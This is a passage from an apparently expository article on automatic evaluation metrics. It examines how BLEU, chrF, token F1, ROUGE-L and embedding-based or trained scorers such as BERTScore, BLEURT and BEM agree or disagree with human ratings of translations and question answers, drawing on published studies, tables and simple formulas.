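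Extra references also don't help much if they all share one style. Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, which researchers call translationese. Literal machine translations score better against a literal reference, and a second literal reference has the same bias. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this on 22 systems that had translated 1,997 English news sentences into German. They asked linguists to rewrite the references as much as possible without changing the meaning, by starting the sentence at a different point, using synonyms and changing the structure. In one example, a literal German reference says that the bells of St Martin's are falling silent because churches in Harlem have problems. The rewritten version says that the problems in Harlem's churches are silencing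 the bells.

BLEU with the original references ranked the systems in nearly the same order as human raters, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.88. The rewritten references raised it to 0.91. Kendall's tau, a stricter measure that compares the systems two at a time, rose from 0.72 to 0.79, which means BLEU ordered roughly eight more of the 231 pairs of systems as people did. Using several references at once was no better than using the rewritten set alone. All four sets together gave a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a tau of 0.75.

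The rewritten references worked better even though raters judged them slightly less accurate than the original translations, at 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100. They produced much lower BLEU scores because fewer n-grams matched. The remaining matches were probably phrases that any good translation would use, whatever its style. Rewriting the references therefore helps to rank systems but makes the scores of individual answers worse, because a faithful candidate in ordinary words scores even lower against a deliberately unusual reference.

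Language models can write paraphrases much more cheaply than linguists can. In *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020), Bawden, Zhang and colleagues started with the reference "This did not bother anybody" and the correct translation "Nobody was bothered by this", which share only the word "this". They trained models to paraphrase English and added the paraphrases to the references used to score machine translations from several languages.

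Adding paraphrased references raised the scores a lot but barely improved their agreement with human ratings. With five extra references from the most varied method, average BLEU rose from 29.8 to 40.1, and with twenty to 47.3. The correlation with human ratings of the systems rose by only about 0.02, with no further gain beyond five paraphrases, whereas the best metrics in that year's official competition beat plain BLEU by an average of 0.079. The paraphrases also still missed some common phrases. In the translations from German and Russian, five paraphrases let "U.S." match 63 more times, but it still went unmatched 136 times.

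To find the reason, Bawden and colleagues examined pairs of translations of the same sentence, one of which people had preferred. For 500 German sentences, they also had two people write paraphrases as varied as possible. Adding these paraphrases as references changed BLEU's choice from wrong to right in 8.30% of pairs and from right to wrong in 6.46%. Each new reference contains some phrases that match good translations and others that match bad ones. BLEU makes this worse by pooling the references, so a candidate can get credit for joining a phrase from one reference to a phrase from another, even if nobody wrote that combination.

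Chang and colleagues report the most favourable result for BLEU on open-ended text. They took 889 requests that people had sent to chatbots, each with two responses and a record of which one the user preferred. BLEU with five references, all written by language models, gave the preferred response the higher score 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer response was right 65.1% of the time, and two reward models were right 76.7% and 77.6% of the time.

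Most of the gain came from the first reference. One reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72%, while one from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is worse than always picking the longer response. Long references also did badly. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.5 times the length of the responses and gave 69.5%. BLEU agreed least with the reward models on mathematics and reasoning. Choosing the better of two responses is easier than deciding whether one response is right. BLEU can pick the better response when it shares headings or a population figure with the reference, even if both responses score very low. In one example from the paper, the winner scored 0.18 and the loser 0.10.

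### Making the answers more alike

The other approach is to reduce the differences between candidate and reference before comparing them. The simplest way is to normalise both texts, as the SQuAD script does when it removes punctuation and articles. Further rules could expand "didn't" to "did not", convert centimetres to metres or turn "seven" into "7". Each rule fixes one kind of difference, and a careless one creates new errors. A script that deletes every punctuation mark turns 1.4 into 14. It also turns "Napoleon's" into "napoleons", which doesn't match "Napoleon". Those two answers are another of the equivalent pairs that scored 0 in the SQuAD ratings.

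Lists of aliases help when the answer is a name. Bulian and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal to look up the reference in Freebase, a large database of facts, and accept every other name listed for the same entity. "USA" could then match "United States". An alias list can't pair "secondary school" with "secondary school teachers", because the two are interchangeable only for some questions.

A third option is to tell the model to answer briefly. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) measures the effect on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. If the reference is "Sweden", the answer "Sweden" scores 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. The experiment gave GPT-4o-mini the conversation in its prompt and changed only the answering instructions. Average F1 was 18.7 with one published prompt, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with a prompt that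 asked for terse answers. This 34-point difference is larger than most differences between competing systems, so F1 scores from papers that used different prompts are not comparable.

*MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical assistants that remember their patients, used LoCoMo for a preliminary experiment. It added an instruction to be concise and counted an answer as correct if its F1 was at least 0.5. This threshold makes the results easier to read, but it can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 and would be marked wrong. If the reference is "7 May 2023", the answer "8 May 2023" shares two of three words, scores 0.67 and would be marked correct.

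The date example comes from *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compares programs that let a language model store and look up facts from earlier conversations. These programs come with different prompts, so their answers vary in length. On the question of when Caroline went to a support group, a full sentence with the correct date, "May 7, 2023", scored 0.375, while the wrong date scored 0.67. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model cut every answer down to its essential part before scoring. The correct answer, shortened to "May 7, 2023", then scored 0.857. It fell short of 1 only because their script counts the comma as a word.

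Ordinary normalisation would not have been enough here. Without punctuation and "the", the full sentence has ten words, three of which match, so its F1 is 0.46, still lower than the wrong date's score.

Shortening the answers raised F1 for all six programs that Wu and colleagues tested this way, by between 0.7 and 7.0 points on a scale of 100. It also moved MemTree above MemoryOS and LightMem above Mem0. Both changes brought the ranking closer to that of a language model that had judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. F1 and the judge disagreed on the order of three of the fifteen pairs of programs before shortening, and on only one afterwards. The judge is an imperfect standard because it was instructed to be generous, but its ranking supports the idea that much of the original F1 ranking reflected answer length.

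The absolute F1 scores stayed low even after shortening. Zep, the best of the six systems, scored 42.9, although the judge accepted 77.8% of its answers. Shortening also removes some of the appeal of overlap scores, because it requires a language model for every answer and that model's mistakes count against the system under test.

### A thousand references per question

Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025), in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*, combined several of these repairs and got much closer to a language-model judge. Their Japanese test has 50 questions on school subjects, such as "What is renewable energy?" Three language models each wrote a million answers to every question. Hand-written rules then removed answers with known mistakes. For the question of how many times a clock's hands overlap in a day (22), the rules discarded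 any answer containing 11 or 23. Another filter dropped answers with unusual character sequences, and a final selection kept 1,000 references per question.

The test doesn't look for the nearest reference. It compares a candidate with all 1,000 at once and averages three scores:

- **Fluency** measures how common the candidate's runs of one to ten characters are among the references.
- **Truthfulness** is roughly the share of its three-character runs that aren't rare in the references.
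- **Helpfulness** is the share of required terms that the answer contains, from a list that a person wrote for each question. An answer about superconductivity has to mention temperature, resistance, zero and magnetism.

Once the references exist, scoring takes little compute and is repeatable. Across 50 language models, the average of the three scores had a correlation of 0.99 with grades from GPT-4o, the best result for string comparison on freely written answers. But the conditions were favourable. The models ranged from nearly useless to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The prompt included twenty solved examples to set the style and asked for about 100 characters, roughly 45 English words. The scores fall as answers get longer than that, and fluency reaches zero at 150 characters.

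The thousand references also seem to matter less for the best models than the hand-written terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.95, 0.96 and 0.88 on fluency, truthfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4o scored 0.92, 0.98 and 0.69. Nearly all of the gap between them is in helpfulness, which is scored with the list of terms. But a false answer can contain every required term. For superconductivity, an answer saying that resistance never falls to zero at any temperature, even in a magnetic field, contains them all. Imajo and colleagues say they have tested the method only on questions with a limited range of answers, and that tasks such as generating ideas or holding a conversation remain open.

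### Why explanations are harder

String comparison can work well for names, dates, quantities and phrases copied from a text if the answers are short and each question has several references, because there are few correct wordings. It can also rank translation systems over a large test set, because the errors average out over many sentences.

The number of correct wordings grows quickly with the length of an explanation. If one 24-word sentence has 10<sup>11</sup> correct versions, five such sentences have 10<sup>55</sup>, even if every version makes the same points in the same order. Each extra reference covers a negligible fraction of these versions and also adds phrases that wrong answers can match.

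Correct explanations can also give different reasons. "Because inspectors found serious cracks" and "because the repairs would have cost more than a new bridge" could both be correct answers about the same closure, but paraphrasing one won't produce the other. If the first were the reference, the second wouldn't be equivalent even under the SQuAD study's definition, which only covers answers that preserve the reference's information. The second answer would match a reference only if someone had thought of that reason in advance and included it.

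Shortening the answers doesn't solve the problem either. A model can easily extract a date, but the value of an explanation often lies in how its parts connect. "The bridge closed because of cracks that inspectors had missed for years" could become "cracks", which omits what a reader may most need to know. Bulian and colleagues studied only short answers and noted that equivalence between long ones could be harder to determine. They raise the possibility of having a model summarise long answers and comparing the summaries, but the result would then depend on whether the summaries kept the right information.

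## How far do overlap scores depart from human judgement?

An overlap score usually puts systems in about the right order when they write in much the same style and differ widely in quality. But when one system phrases its answers differently from the rest, the score can put the best system near the bottom.

### The translation system that BLEU ranked sixth

The best-known case is from NIST's 2005 machine translation test, which used both human ratings and BLEU scores. In the Arabic-to-English part, the entry that people rated highest came sixth by BLEU.

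Callison-Burch and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of seven entries with their average human ratings. Two judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency, then looked at a reference translation and scored adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content the sentence expressed. For adequacy, R², the share of the variation in ratings that a linear fit to BLEU explains, was 0.14 with all seven entries and 0.87 without the entry that people had ranked first. For fluency, leaving out the same entry raised R² from 0.002 to 0.742.

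English speakers produced the top-rated entry without seeing the Arabic text, by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same collection of translated texts, and most were tuned to raise BLEU. These six tended to make similar mistakes in similar wording, so among them a higher BLEU score usually did mean a better translation.

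In one example, a good and a bad translation of the same sentence matched the references about equally often, which is what BLEU measures. In the reference, Iran had announced that Kharazi would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. The edited entry had "will not attend" for "would boycott" and "interfering" for "meddling", and the judges gave it 4s and 5s. The system with the second-highest BLEU score left out the boycott and garbled the accusation, and it got 2s and 3s. The edited entry shared 24 single words, 19 pairs, 15 triples and 12 four-word sequences with the references, and the other system's translation shared 27, 20, 15 and 10.

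People had polished the winning entry, which may have made the comparison unfair, so Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second test with only automatic systems. They compared Systran, which translated by hand-written rules, with two statistical systems for French to English. One statistical system had learned from the full training data and the other from 1/64 of it, a fraction they chose because it gave a BLEU score close to Systran's but still higher. Three people rated 300 sentences from each system, and the ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that BLEU might be valid only for comparing sufficiently similar systems.

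### Translation since 2025

WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, collects human ratings of new systems and uses them to test automatic metrics. In the years before 2025, metrics trained on past human ratings did better in these tests than the overlap scores BLEU and chrF.

The November 2025 results broke that pattern. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared dozens of metrics on 14 language pairs, with translations from around 20 systems for each pair. They measured each metric's agreement with human raters at two levels. The system-level figure reflects how often the metric and the raters agreed on which of two translation systems was better, and how clearly. The passage-level figure reflects how often they agreed on which of two translations of the same passage was better.

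| Scoring method | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, trained metric, with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22, trained metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Both overlap scores beat both trained metrics at the system and passage levels, and only language-model judges were clearly better than chrF at ranking whole systems. The passage-level figures need some caution, because the control in the last row comes within 0.06 of chrF without seeing the original text or the reference, so it has no way to measure accuracy. The methods chrF beat at this level are weak, and its score for a single paragraph is still a poor guide to how a person would judge that paragraph.

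Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs further analysis. They point out that the 2025 texts were deliberately difficult, that the passages were longer and fewer than before, and that the languages and the quality of the translations varied more. To check whether the new way of measuring system-level agreement was responsible, they also tried an older, simpler measure, but chrF's figure changed only from 0.789 to 0.783.

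Part of the result arose because some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis with systems selected to allow for this, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF barely moved, at 0.786. A trained metric can lose its value as a measure once developers optimise for it, as ROUGE did for summaries. The choice of passages may also have favoured chrF, because people rated only the half that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF.

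*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) compared several models' translations between Spanish and Esperanto. BLEU's agreement with human judgement was close to random for translations into Esperanto and moderate for translations into Spanish. chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, agreed with human judgement less than the trained metrics COMET and MetricX did, even though neither of those had been tuned on Esperanto.

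*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports very high correlations with human ratings, 0.94 for BLEU and 0.97 for chrF++, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The study used 168 sentence pairs from four languages, chosen so that the scores would range from low to high. The published p-values match these correlations for only seven data points, so each point must be an average over many sentences.

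The two findings are compatible. The crisis study tested whether the scores, averaged over many sentences, could separate poor translation from good. The Esperanto study tested, among other things, whether they could put different translations of the same sentence in the right order. The first task is much easier. The crisis study used its results to estimate the lowest scores for a usable translation, 23.49 for BLEU and 45.11 for chrF++. Thresholds like these could help a team set aside hopeless output in a similar setting, but they would be little help in choosing between two systems that both score well above them.

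### Why wordy systems lose most

Question answering gives the clearest evidence that overlap scores can get a ranking wrong. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) re-graded 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches with short reference answers. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written each one, and they could search the web for evidence. A third person settled the 202 answers on which they disagreed.

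Ten of the systems looked up passages and returned short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered from memory. One received only the question, and the other first saw 64 solved examples from the dataset. The table below shows both InstructGPT versions and three of the other ten systems. The last column is the exact-match score divided by the human score, which gives the share of acceptable answers that exact match credited.

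| System | Exact match (%) | Token F1 | Accepted by people (%) | Share credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 18% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 45% |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 78% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 69% |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 73% |

InstructGPT with no examples was last by exact match, 33 points behind the next retrieval system. People rated it level with R2-D2, which was second by exact match. With 64 examples, people rated InstructGPT the best of all 12 systems, but it was second to last by both exact match and F1. The examples raised its exact-match score by 21.3 points but its human score by only 4.4, so the model mainly learned the expected format from them.

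Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1, where 0 means no relation. A language model that graded the same answers reached 0.75, though it accepted some made-up answers. The low figures for the overlap scores come almost entirely from the two InstructGPT versions. The published scores of the other ten systems give a tau of about 0.66 for exact match and 0.84 for F1. F1 ranked these ten similar systems well but failed on the two that wrote differently, the same pattern as in 2005.

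A little algebra shows why. Let a be the share of a system's answers that are acceptable, f the average credit that the metric gives to an acceptable answer, and w the average credit it gives to a wrong one. The system's test score is then

$$S = a f + (1-a)\,w$$

If f and w are the same for every system, and f is larger than w, then S rises and falls with a, so the ranking is right even if every score is too low. The ranking can be wrong when f differs between systems. For exact match, w is 0 and the last column of the table gives f, which is between 69% and 78% for all ten retrieval systems but 18% and 45% for InstructGPT.

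The main reason f differs is length. If the reference has r words and the candidate has n words, including the whole reference, then precision is r/n, recall is 1, and

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{n+r}$$

One of Kamalloo and colleagues' examples pairs the reference "1995" with the answer "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." The answer has seven words once the scoring script drops "the", so its F1 is 2/8, or 0.25. A 20-word answer containing the same year would get less than 0.10. Character-level F1 also falls as the answer gets longer. Two systems that give the same correct facts can therefore get very different scores because one of them answers in sentences.

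Human judges in this study accepted 493 answers that matched no reference. More than half of these reworded a reference slightly, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" or "s block" for "s-block". Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that simple patterns could catch most of the mismatches. They checked this on CuratedTREC, a 20-year-old dataset whose references are regular expressions, text patterns that allow for several spellings. The automatic ranking of models on this dataset mostly agreed with the human one, except in the order of the two InstructGPT versions.

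Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, used a different fix. They required an exact match from FiD, a system that gives short answers, but counted a language model's answer as correct if it contained a reference answer anywhere, which removes the penalty for length. The table compares the resulting scores with human grades on 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA.

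| System | Natural Questions: matching | Natural Questions: people | TriviaQA: matching | TriviaQA: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.45 |
| FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |

On TriviaQA, string matching underrated all five systems by 7 to 8 points and ranked them in the same order as people did. On Natural Questions, it underrated FiD by 9.7 points and the language models by 14.5 to 17.0, which moved FiD above ChatGPT-3.5. The error on Natural Questions is more harmful because it would lead a reader to choose the wrong system. A uniform error of 8 points would matter only to someone who wanted to know how often a system is right.

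Individual grades were less reliable than the rankings. Matching agreed with the human grade on 80% to 90% of answers to Natural Questions, depending on the system, while a second person agreed on about 96%. Searching for the reference inside the answer also gives full credit to an answer that mentions the right name and then settles on another person.

The systems in these two studies are out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model that answers in sentences. It affects current chatbots more than those older systems unless the prompt asks for short answers, which is why changing only the prompt could move F1 by 34 points in the memory experiment described earlier.

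### Detectors that detected length

Wrong grades can also undermine research that relies on them. To test methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model, researchers need to know which answers are false. Many have labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below a threshold, commonly 0.3.

Labelling every answer with a ROUGE-L below 0.3 as a hallucination marks long answers as false even when they are correct. If an answer of n words contains the whole r-word reference in order, its ROUGE-L is 2r/(n+r), the same as its F1. This falls below 0.3 when n is more than about 5.67 times r, so with a two-word reference, a correct answer of 12 words or more counts as a hallucination. A detector that responds to length will then seem to detect falsehood when it is tested against these labels.

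*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how using ROUGE-L to label answers affects the evaluation of systems that detect false ones. The study labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from three datasets, once by ROUGE-L and once by asking GPT-4o-mini whether each answer was correct. It then scored six detectors against each set of labels by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four of the detectors on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open.

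| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks how far their meanings differ, moved from fourth place to first. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found its own words, fell from apparently good to barely better than chance. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides the loss by the lower score, and the drop is 31% relative to the original 0.852. Comparing the scores with 0.5, the score for guessing, is more useful and shows that perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

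The study also tried detectors that used only the length of the answers, such as the average length and how much it varied. These matched or beat more sophisticated methods, including semantic entropy. This supports the idea that the published detectors had partly been measuring length.

To check the labels, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers. They found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L had labelled false were false, compared with 74% of those the language-model judge had labelled false. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these figures overstate how often ROUGE-L is wrong in general. The judge also made mistakes, so the corrected scores in the table are estimates too.

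The size of the distortion depended on both the model and the method being scored. On Llama's answers, averaged over the three datasets, perplexity scored 0.715 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.725 with judge labels, while eRank fell from 0.765 to 0.638. Giving the models five solved examples, which encouraged answers in the expected format, reduced eRank's drop between ROUGE-L and judge labels on Llama from 16.7% to 4.2%. Perplexity's drop on Mistral changed little, from 22.4% to 20.0%.

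### When F1 gave the same answer as a judge

Some recent studies checked an overlap score against a language-model judge and found that the choice made little difference. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) measured how much worse systems that look up documents before answering do when a user reveals a question bit by bit over a conversation instead of all at once. They used 750 questions that require combining several facts, with token-level F1 as the main measure.

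Handa and Azad worried that F1 might exaggerate the loss from giving a question in pieces, because it penalises correct answers in different words. So they had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers of three of their ten models as correct or incorrect. The average F1 fell from 42.5 to 38.5 when the question came in pieces, a gap of 4.1 points before rounding. The average score from GPT-4o-mini's grades fell from 44.1 to 40.3, a gap of 3.8. Across all combinations of model, dataset and retrieval method, the gaps under the two measures correlated at 0.94.

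F1 and the judge agreed less closely on individual methods. The gap for BM25, a keyword search, was 6.6 points by F1 and 7.7 by the judge. For models that answered without looking anything up, it was 5.1 by F1 and 3.4 by the judge. The main conclusion, that conversation makes the systems worse, doesn't depend on the metric, but a claim that one method loses a point more than another might depend on it.

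Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, replaced a judge with F1 in a method that trains a model so that its consistency indicates its accuracy. The method samples several answers to each question, then rewards correct answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. It must therefore decide whether each pair of answers means the same thing. With 16 answers per question, there are 120 pairs to compare and 16 answers to check against the reference, so comparing pairs makes up most of the judging.

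Yu and colleagues tried counting two answers as equivalent when their token-level F1 reached a threshold. For each model family, they chose the threshold that agreed best with the judge, which was 0.50 for Llama and Mistral and 0.80 for Qwen. AUROC here measures how well a model's consistency separates questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. When F1 replaced the judge, AUROC averaged over four datasets fell by between 0.023 (Llama) and 0.062 (Mistral). The other main measure, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, changed by less than 0.01 on average.

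Most of the loss came from questions whose answers varied in wording. On HotpotQA, where answers are short names and phrases, the F1 version stayed within 0.019 of the judge version for every model. On MS MARCO, where answers are free-form sentences, it scored 0.149 lower for Qwen and 0.131 lower for Mistral. Yu and colleagues think F1 split paraphrases of the same answer into separate groups because they shared few words.

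Both experiments kept answers short. Handa and Azad told the models to put the final answer after a marker, and both F1 and the judge scored only that part, so a long explanation before it did not lower either score. HotpotQA's answers are naturally short. Short answers leave little to rephrase, so f in the formula above stays high.

Both experiments also compared like with like. Handa and Azad gave the same questions to the same models in two conditions, so each model's style was much the same on both sides. If f and w don't change between the conditions, the difference between the two scores is

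$$S_1-S_2=(a_1-a_2)(f-w)$$

A metric that undercounts correct answers then shrinks the gap but can't reverse it. Yu and colleagues used F1 to compare a model's answers with one another, and these tend to be alike in length and phrasing. They used a language model to compare answers with the reference, where a difference in style would do the most harm.

The assumption that f stays constant can fail even for one model. If a new prompt makes the model give longer explanations, f drops although the model's knowledge is the same. Comparing the average answer length under the two prompts is a quick way to notice this. If one set of answers is much longer, an F1 gap between the two sets is hard to interpret.

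### When the exact string is the answer

In some tasks a paraphrase is a mistake. A transcript should contain the words the speaker said, and a model asked to recite a law or a poem should reproduce the text. In these tasks the reference is the only right answer, or nearly the only one, so comparing strings is the correct test.

Speech recognition uses word error rate, the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the transcript into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference:

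$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Callison-Burch and colleagues contrast translation with speech transcription, where the speaker's words have one order and a metric should require that order. Translators can legitimately choose different words and order phrases differently, so BLEU's designers replaced strict edit distance with n-gram matching and several references.

Character-level F1 is therefore a poor choice even for these tasks, which suit string comparison best. If someone dictates the phone number 0171 945 3820 and the transcript has 0171 954 3820, character-level F1 is 1.00, as it was for 1997 against 1979. Edit distance counts two wrong digits out of eleven, an error rate of 0.18. Exact match gives 0, which is the most useful score because a call to the transcribed number would reach the wrong person.

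Scoring speech transcripts still takes some judgement, because "twenty-five" and "25" sound the same and a fair test has to convert both to one form before comparing them. Word error rate also gives every word the same weight, as the other scores do. If the correct transcript is "the bridge was unsafe", then "the bridge was safe" and "a bridge was unsafe" both have an error rate of 0.25.

A score called character-level F1 does work well when the task is to mark places in a text. In another part of the 2025 WMT evaluation, systems had to find the errors in a translation, and the organisers compared the characters each system marked with those people had marked. For example, if the correct translation is "We don't speak Italian" and the machine wrote "I don't speak Spanish", a person might mark "I" and "Spanish" as errors, which is eight characters. A system that marks only "Spanish" finds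 seven of the eight, so its F1 is 14/15, or 0.93. The score counts positions in the sentence, so an "s" in "speak" can't match an "s" in "Spanish", and scrambled text can't earn credit.

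## Do scores based on embeddings or trained models fix the problem?

These scores fix part of the problem. They compare numbers that a neural network has learned to associate with words, so "dangerous" can get credit when the reference word is "unsafe". But most of them still give high scores to wrong answers that repeat the reference's words, and they often miss a changed date or an added "not".

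### Matching words by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network produces for a piece of text. The network typically learns by predicting hidden words in a very large collection of text, and words that fit the same gaps end up with similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists by treating each as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many networks also take account of the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one list beside "river" and another beside "loan".

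Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, built a metric on such embeddings. The name refers to BERT, the language model that first supplied them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the reference and the candidate through the model separately, to get an embedding for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token.
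3. For each reference token, keep only the highest similarity. The average of these is recall. Do the same for each candidate token to get precision.
4. Take the harmonic mean of the two.

$$\text{Rec}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_{c\in C}\cos(r,c),\qquad P=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\max_{r\in R}\cos(r,c),\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,P\,\text{Rec}}{P+\text{Rec}}$$

If the cosine were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, this would be token-level F1 without the cap on repeated words.

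In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars". So does METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts word stems and listed synonyms. Token-level F1 also ranks them in the wrong order, giving the first sentence 0.44 and the paraphrase 0.25. The similarities in this table are invented, but they show how BERTScore can reverse the order.

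| Reference word | Best match in "consumers prefer imported cars" | Best match in "people like visiting places abroad" |
|---|---|---|
| people | consumers, 0.80 | people, 0.95 |
| like | prefer, 0.85 | like, 0.95 |
| foreign | imported, 0.90 | abroad, 0.70 |
| cars | cars, 0.95 | places, 0.40 |
| Recall (average) | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For the first candidate, precision equals recall, so F1 is 0.88. The second has two words, "visiting" and "places", that match nothing well. If each gets 0.40, precision is 0.68 and F1 is 0.71.

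Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human ratings of translations from 2018. It improved on BLEU most for single sentences, where Kendall's tau with the human ratings rose from 0.415 to 0.550 for translations from German into English and from 0.178 to 0.264 for translations from Chinese. For whole German-to-English systems, BLEU already had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ratings, which left little room for improvement. BERTScore was slower but still fast, taking 15.6 seconds to score 2,998 sentences on one graphics card, against 5.4 seconds for BLEU.

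### Learning from human ratings

Unlike BERTScore, which uses no human grades, *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trains BERT to take the reference and the candidate together and predict the rating a person would give.

Human ratings are scarce (the 2017 training set had only 5,360), so BLEURT was trained on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs before it was trained on ratings. These pairs were made by damaging or rewording 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia, for example by translating a sentence into French or German and back. For each pair, the model learned to predict nine signals, which included BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and whether one sentence implied or contradicted the other.

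On 2017 translations into English from seven languages, the average Kendall's tau with human ratings was 0.324 for BLEU, 0.396 for chrF++, 0.580 for the better version of BERTScore and 0.625 for BLEURT. Without training on the artificial pairs, BLEURT got 0.598. Most of the improvement over BLEU therefore came from the embeddings, and training on human ratings added a little more.

COMET compares a translation with the original sentence as well as the reference. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained three versions of COMET, each on a different kind of human judgement: ratings of overall quality, the amount of editing a person needed to correct each translation, and detailed records of errors. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that overall ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, are still the most plentiful training data for such metrics.

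Metrics that work well for translation don't necessarily work well for judging answers. COMET's input includes a source text, and question answering has no natural equivalent because an answer isn't a translation of its question. BLEURT can compare two answers, but on Bulian and colleagues' SQuAD ratings it agreed with people on 73% of pairs, slightly less often than token-level F1 did.

### Metrics made for answers

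Semantic Answer Similarity (SAS) compares the two answers without using the question. In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) joined the answers into one input so that the model could compare their words directly. The model was trained on a benchmark of general sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, which contained no question answering data.

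SAS was tested on 942 pairs of SQuAD answers that people had labelled as different, roughly similar or equivalent. For the 566 pairs with no words in common, SAS had a correlation of 0.56 with the human labels, compared with 0.27 for BERTScore and 0.61 between two human annotators. On answers that systems gave to NQ-Open questions, the correlation for SAS was only 0.31 for pairs with no shared words.

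*Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) repeated the SQuAD calculation after removing a few duplicates and got a correlation of 0.36 instead of 0.56. The two papers may have used different kinds of correlation, since the original paper's 0.49 on the German data equals the later paper's Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, while the later paper's rank correlation is 0.43. SAS had no clear advantage by rank correlation when the answers shared no words.

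Bulian and colleagues trained their classifier, BEM, on 9,090 of their own ratings. It takes the question, the reference and the candidate, and predicts whether the candidate can replace the reference in the sense defined earlier. The table shows how often each metric agreed with the human verdict on pairs that did not match exactly. The tuned figures use the cut-off that worked best on the training ratings.

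| Metric | Agreement (%) | Agreement, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7 | – |
| BERTScore | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| BLEURT | 73.0 | – |
| Token F1 | 76.0 | 82.9 |
| BEM | 89.7 | 89.8 |

Including the question raised accuracy slightly on one system's answers, from 89.3% with the two answers alone to 90.7%. Adding the passage lowered it to 89.5%, perhaps because passages are long and seldom matter. BEM's estimates of how often three question-answering systems were right were all within 1.4 points of the human figures. BEM also matched manual judgments on 87% of 300 answers to NQ-Open questions.

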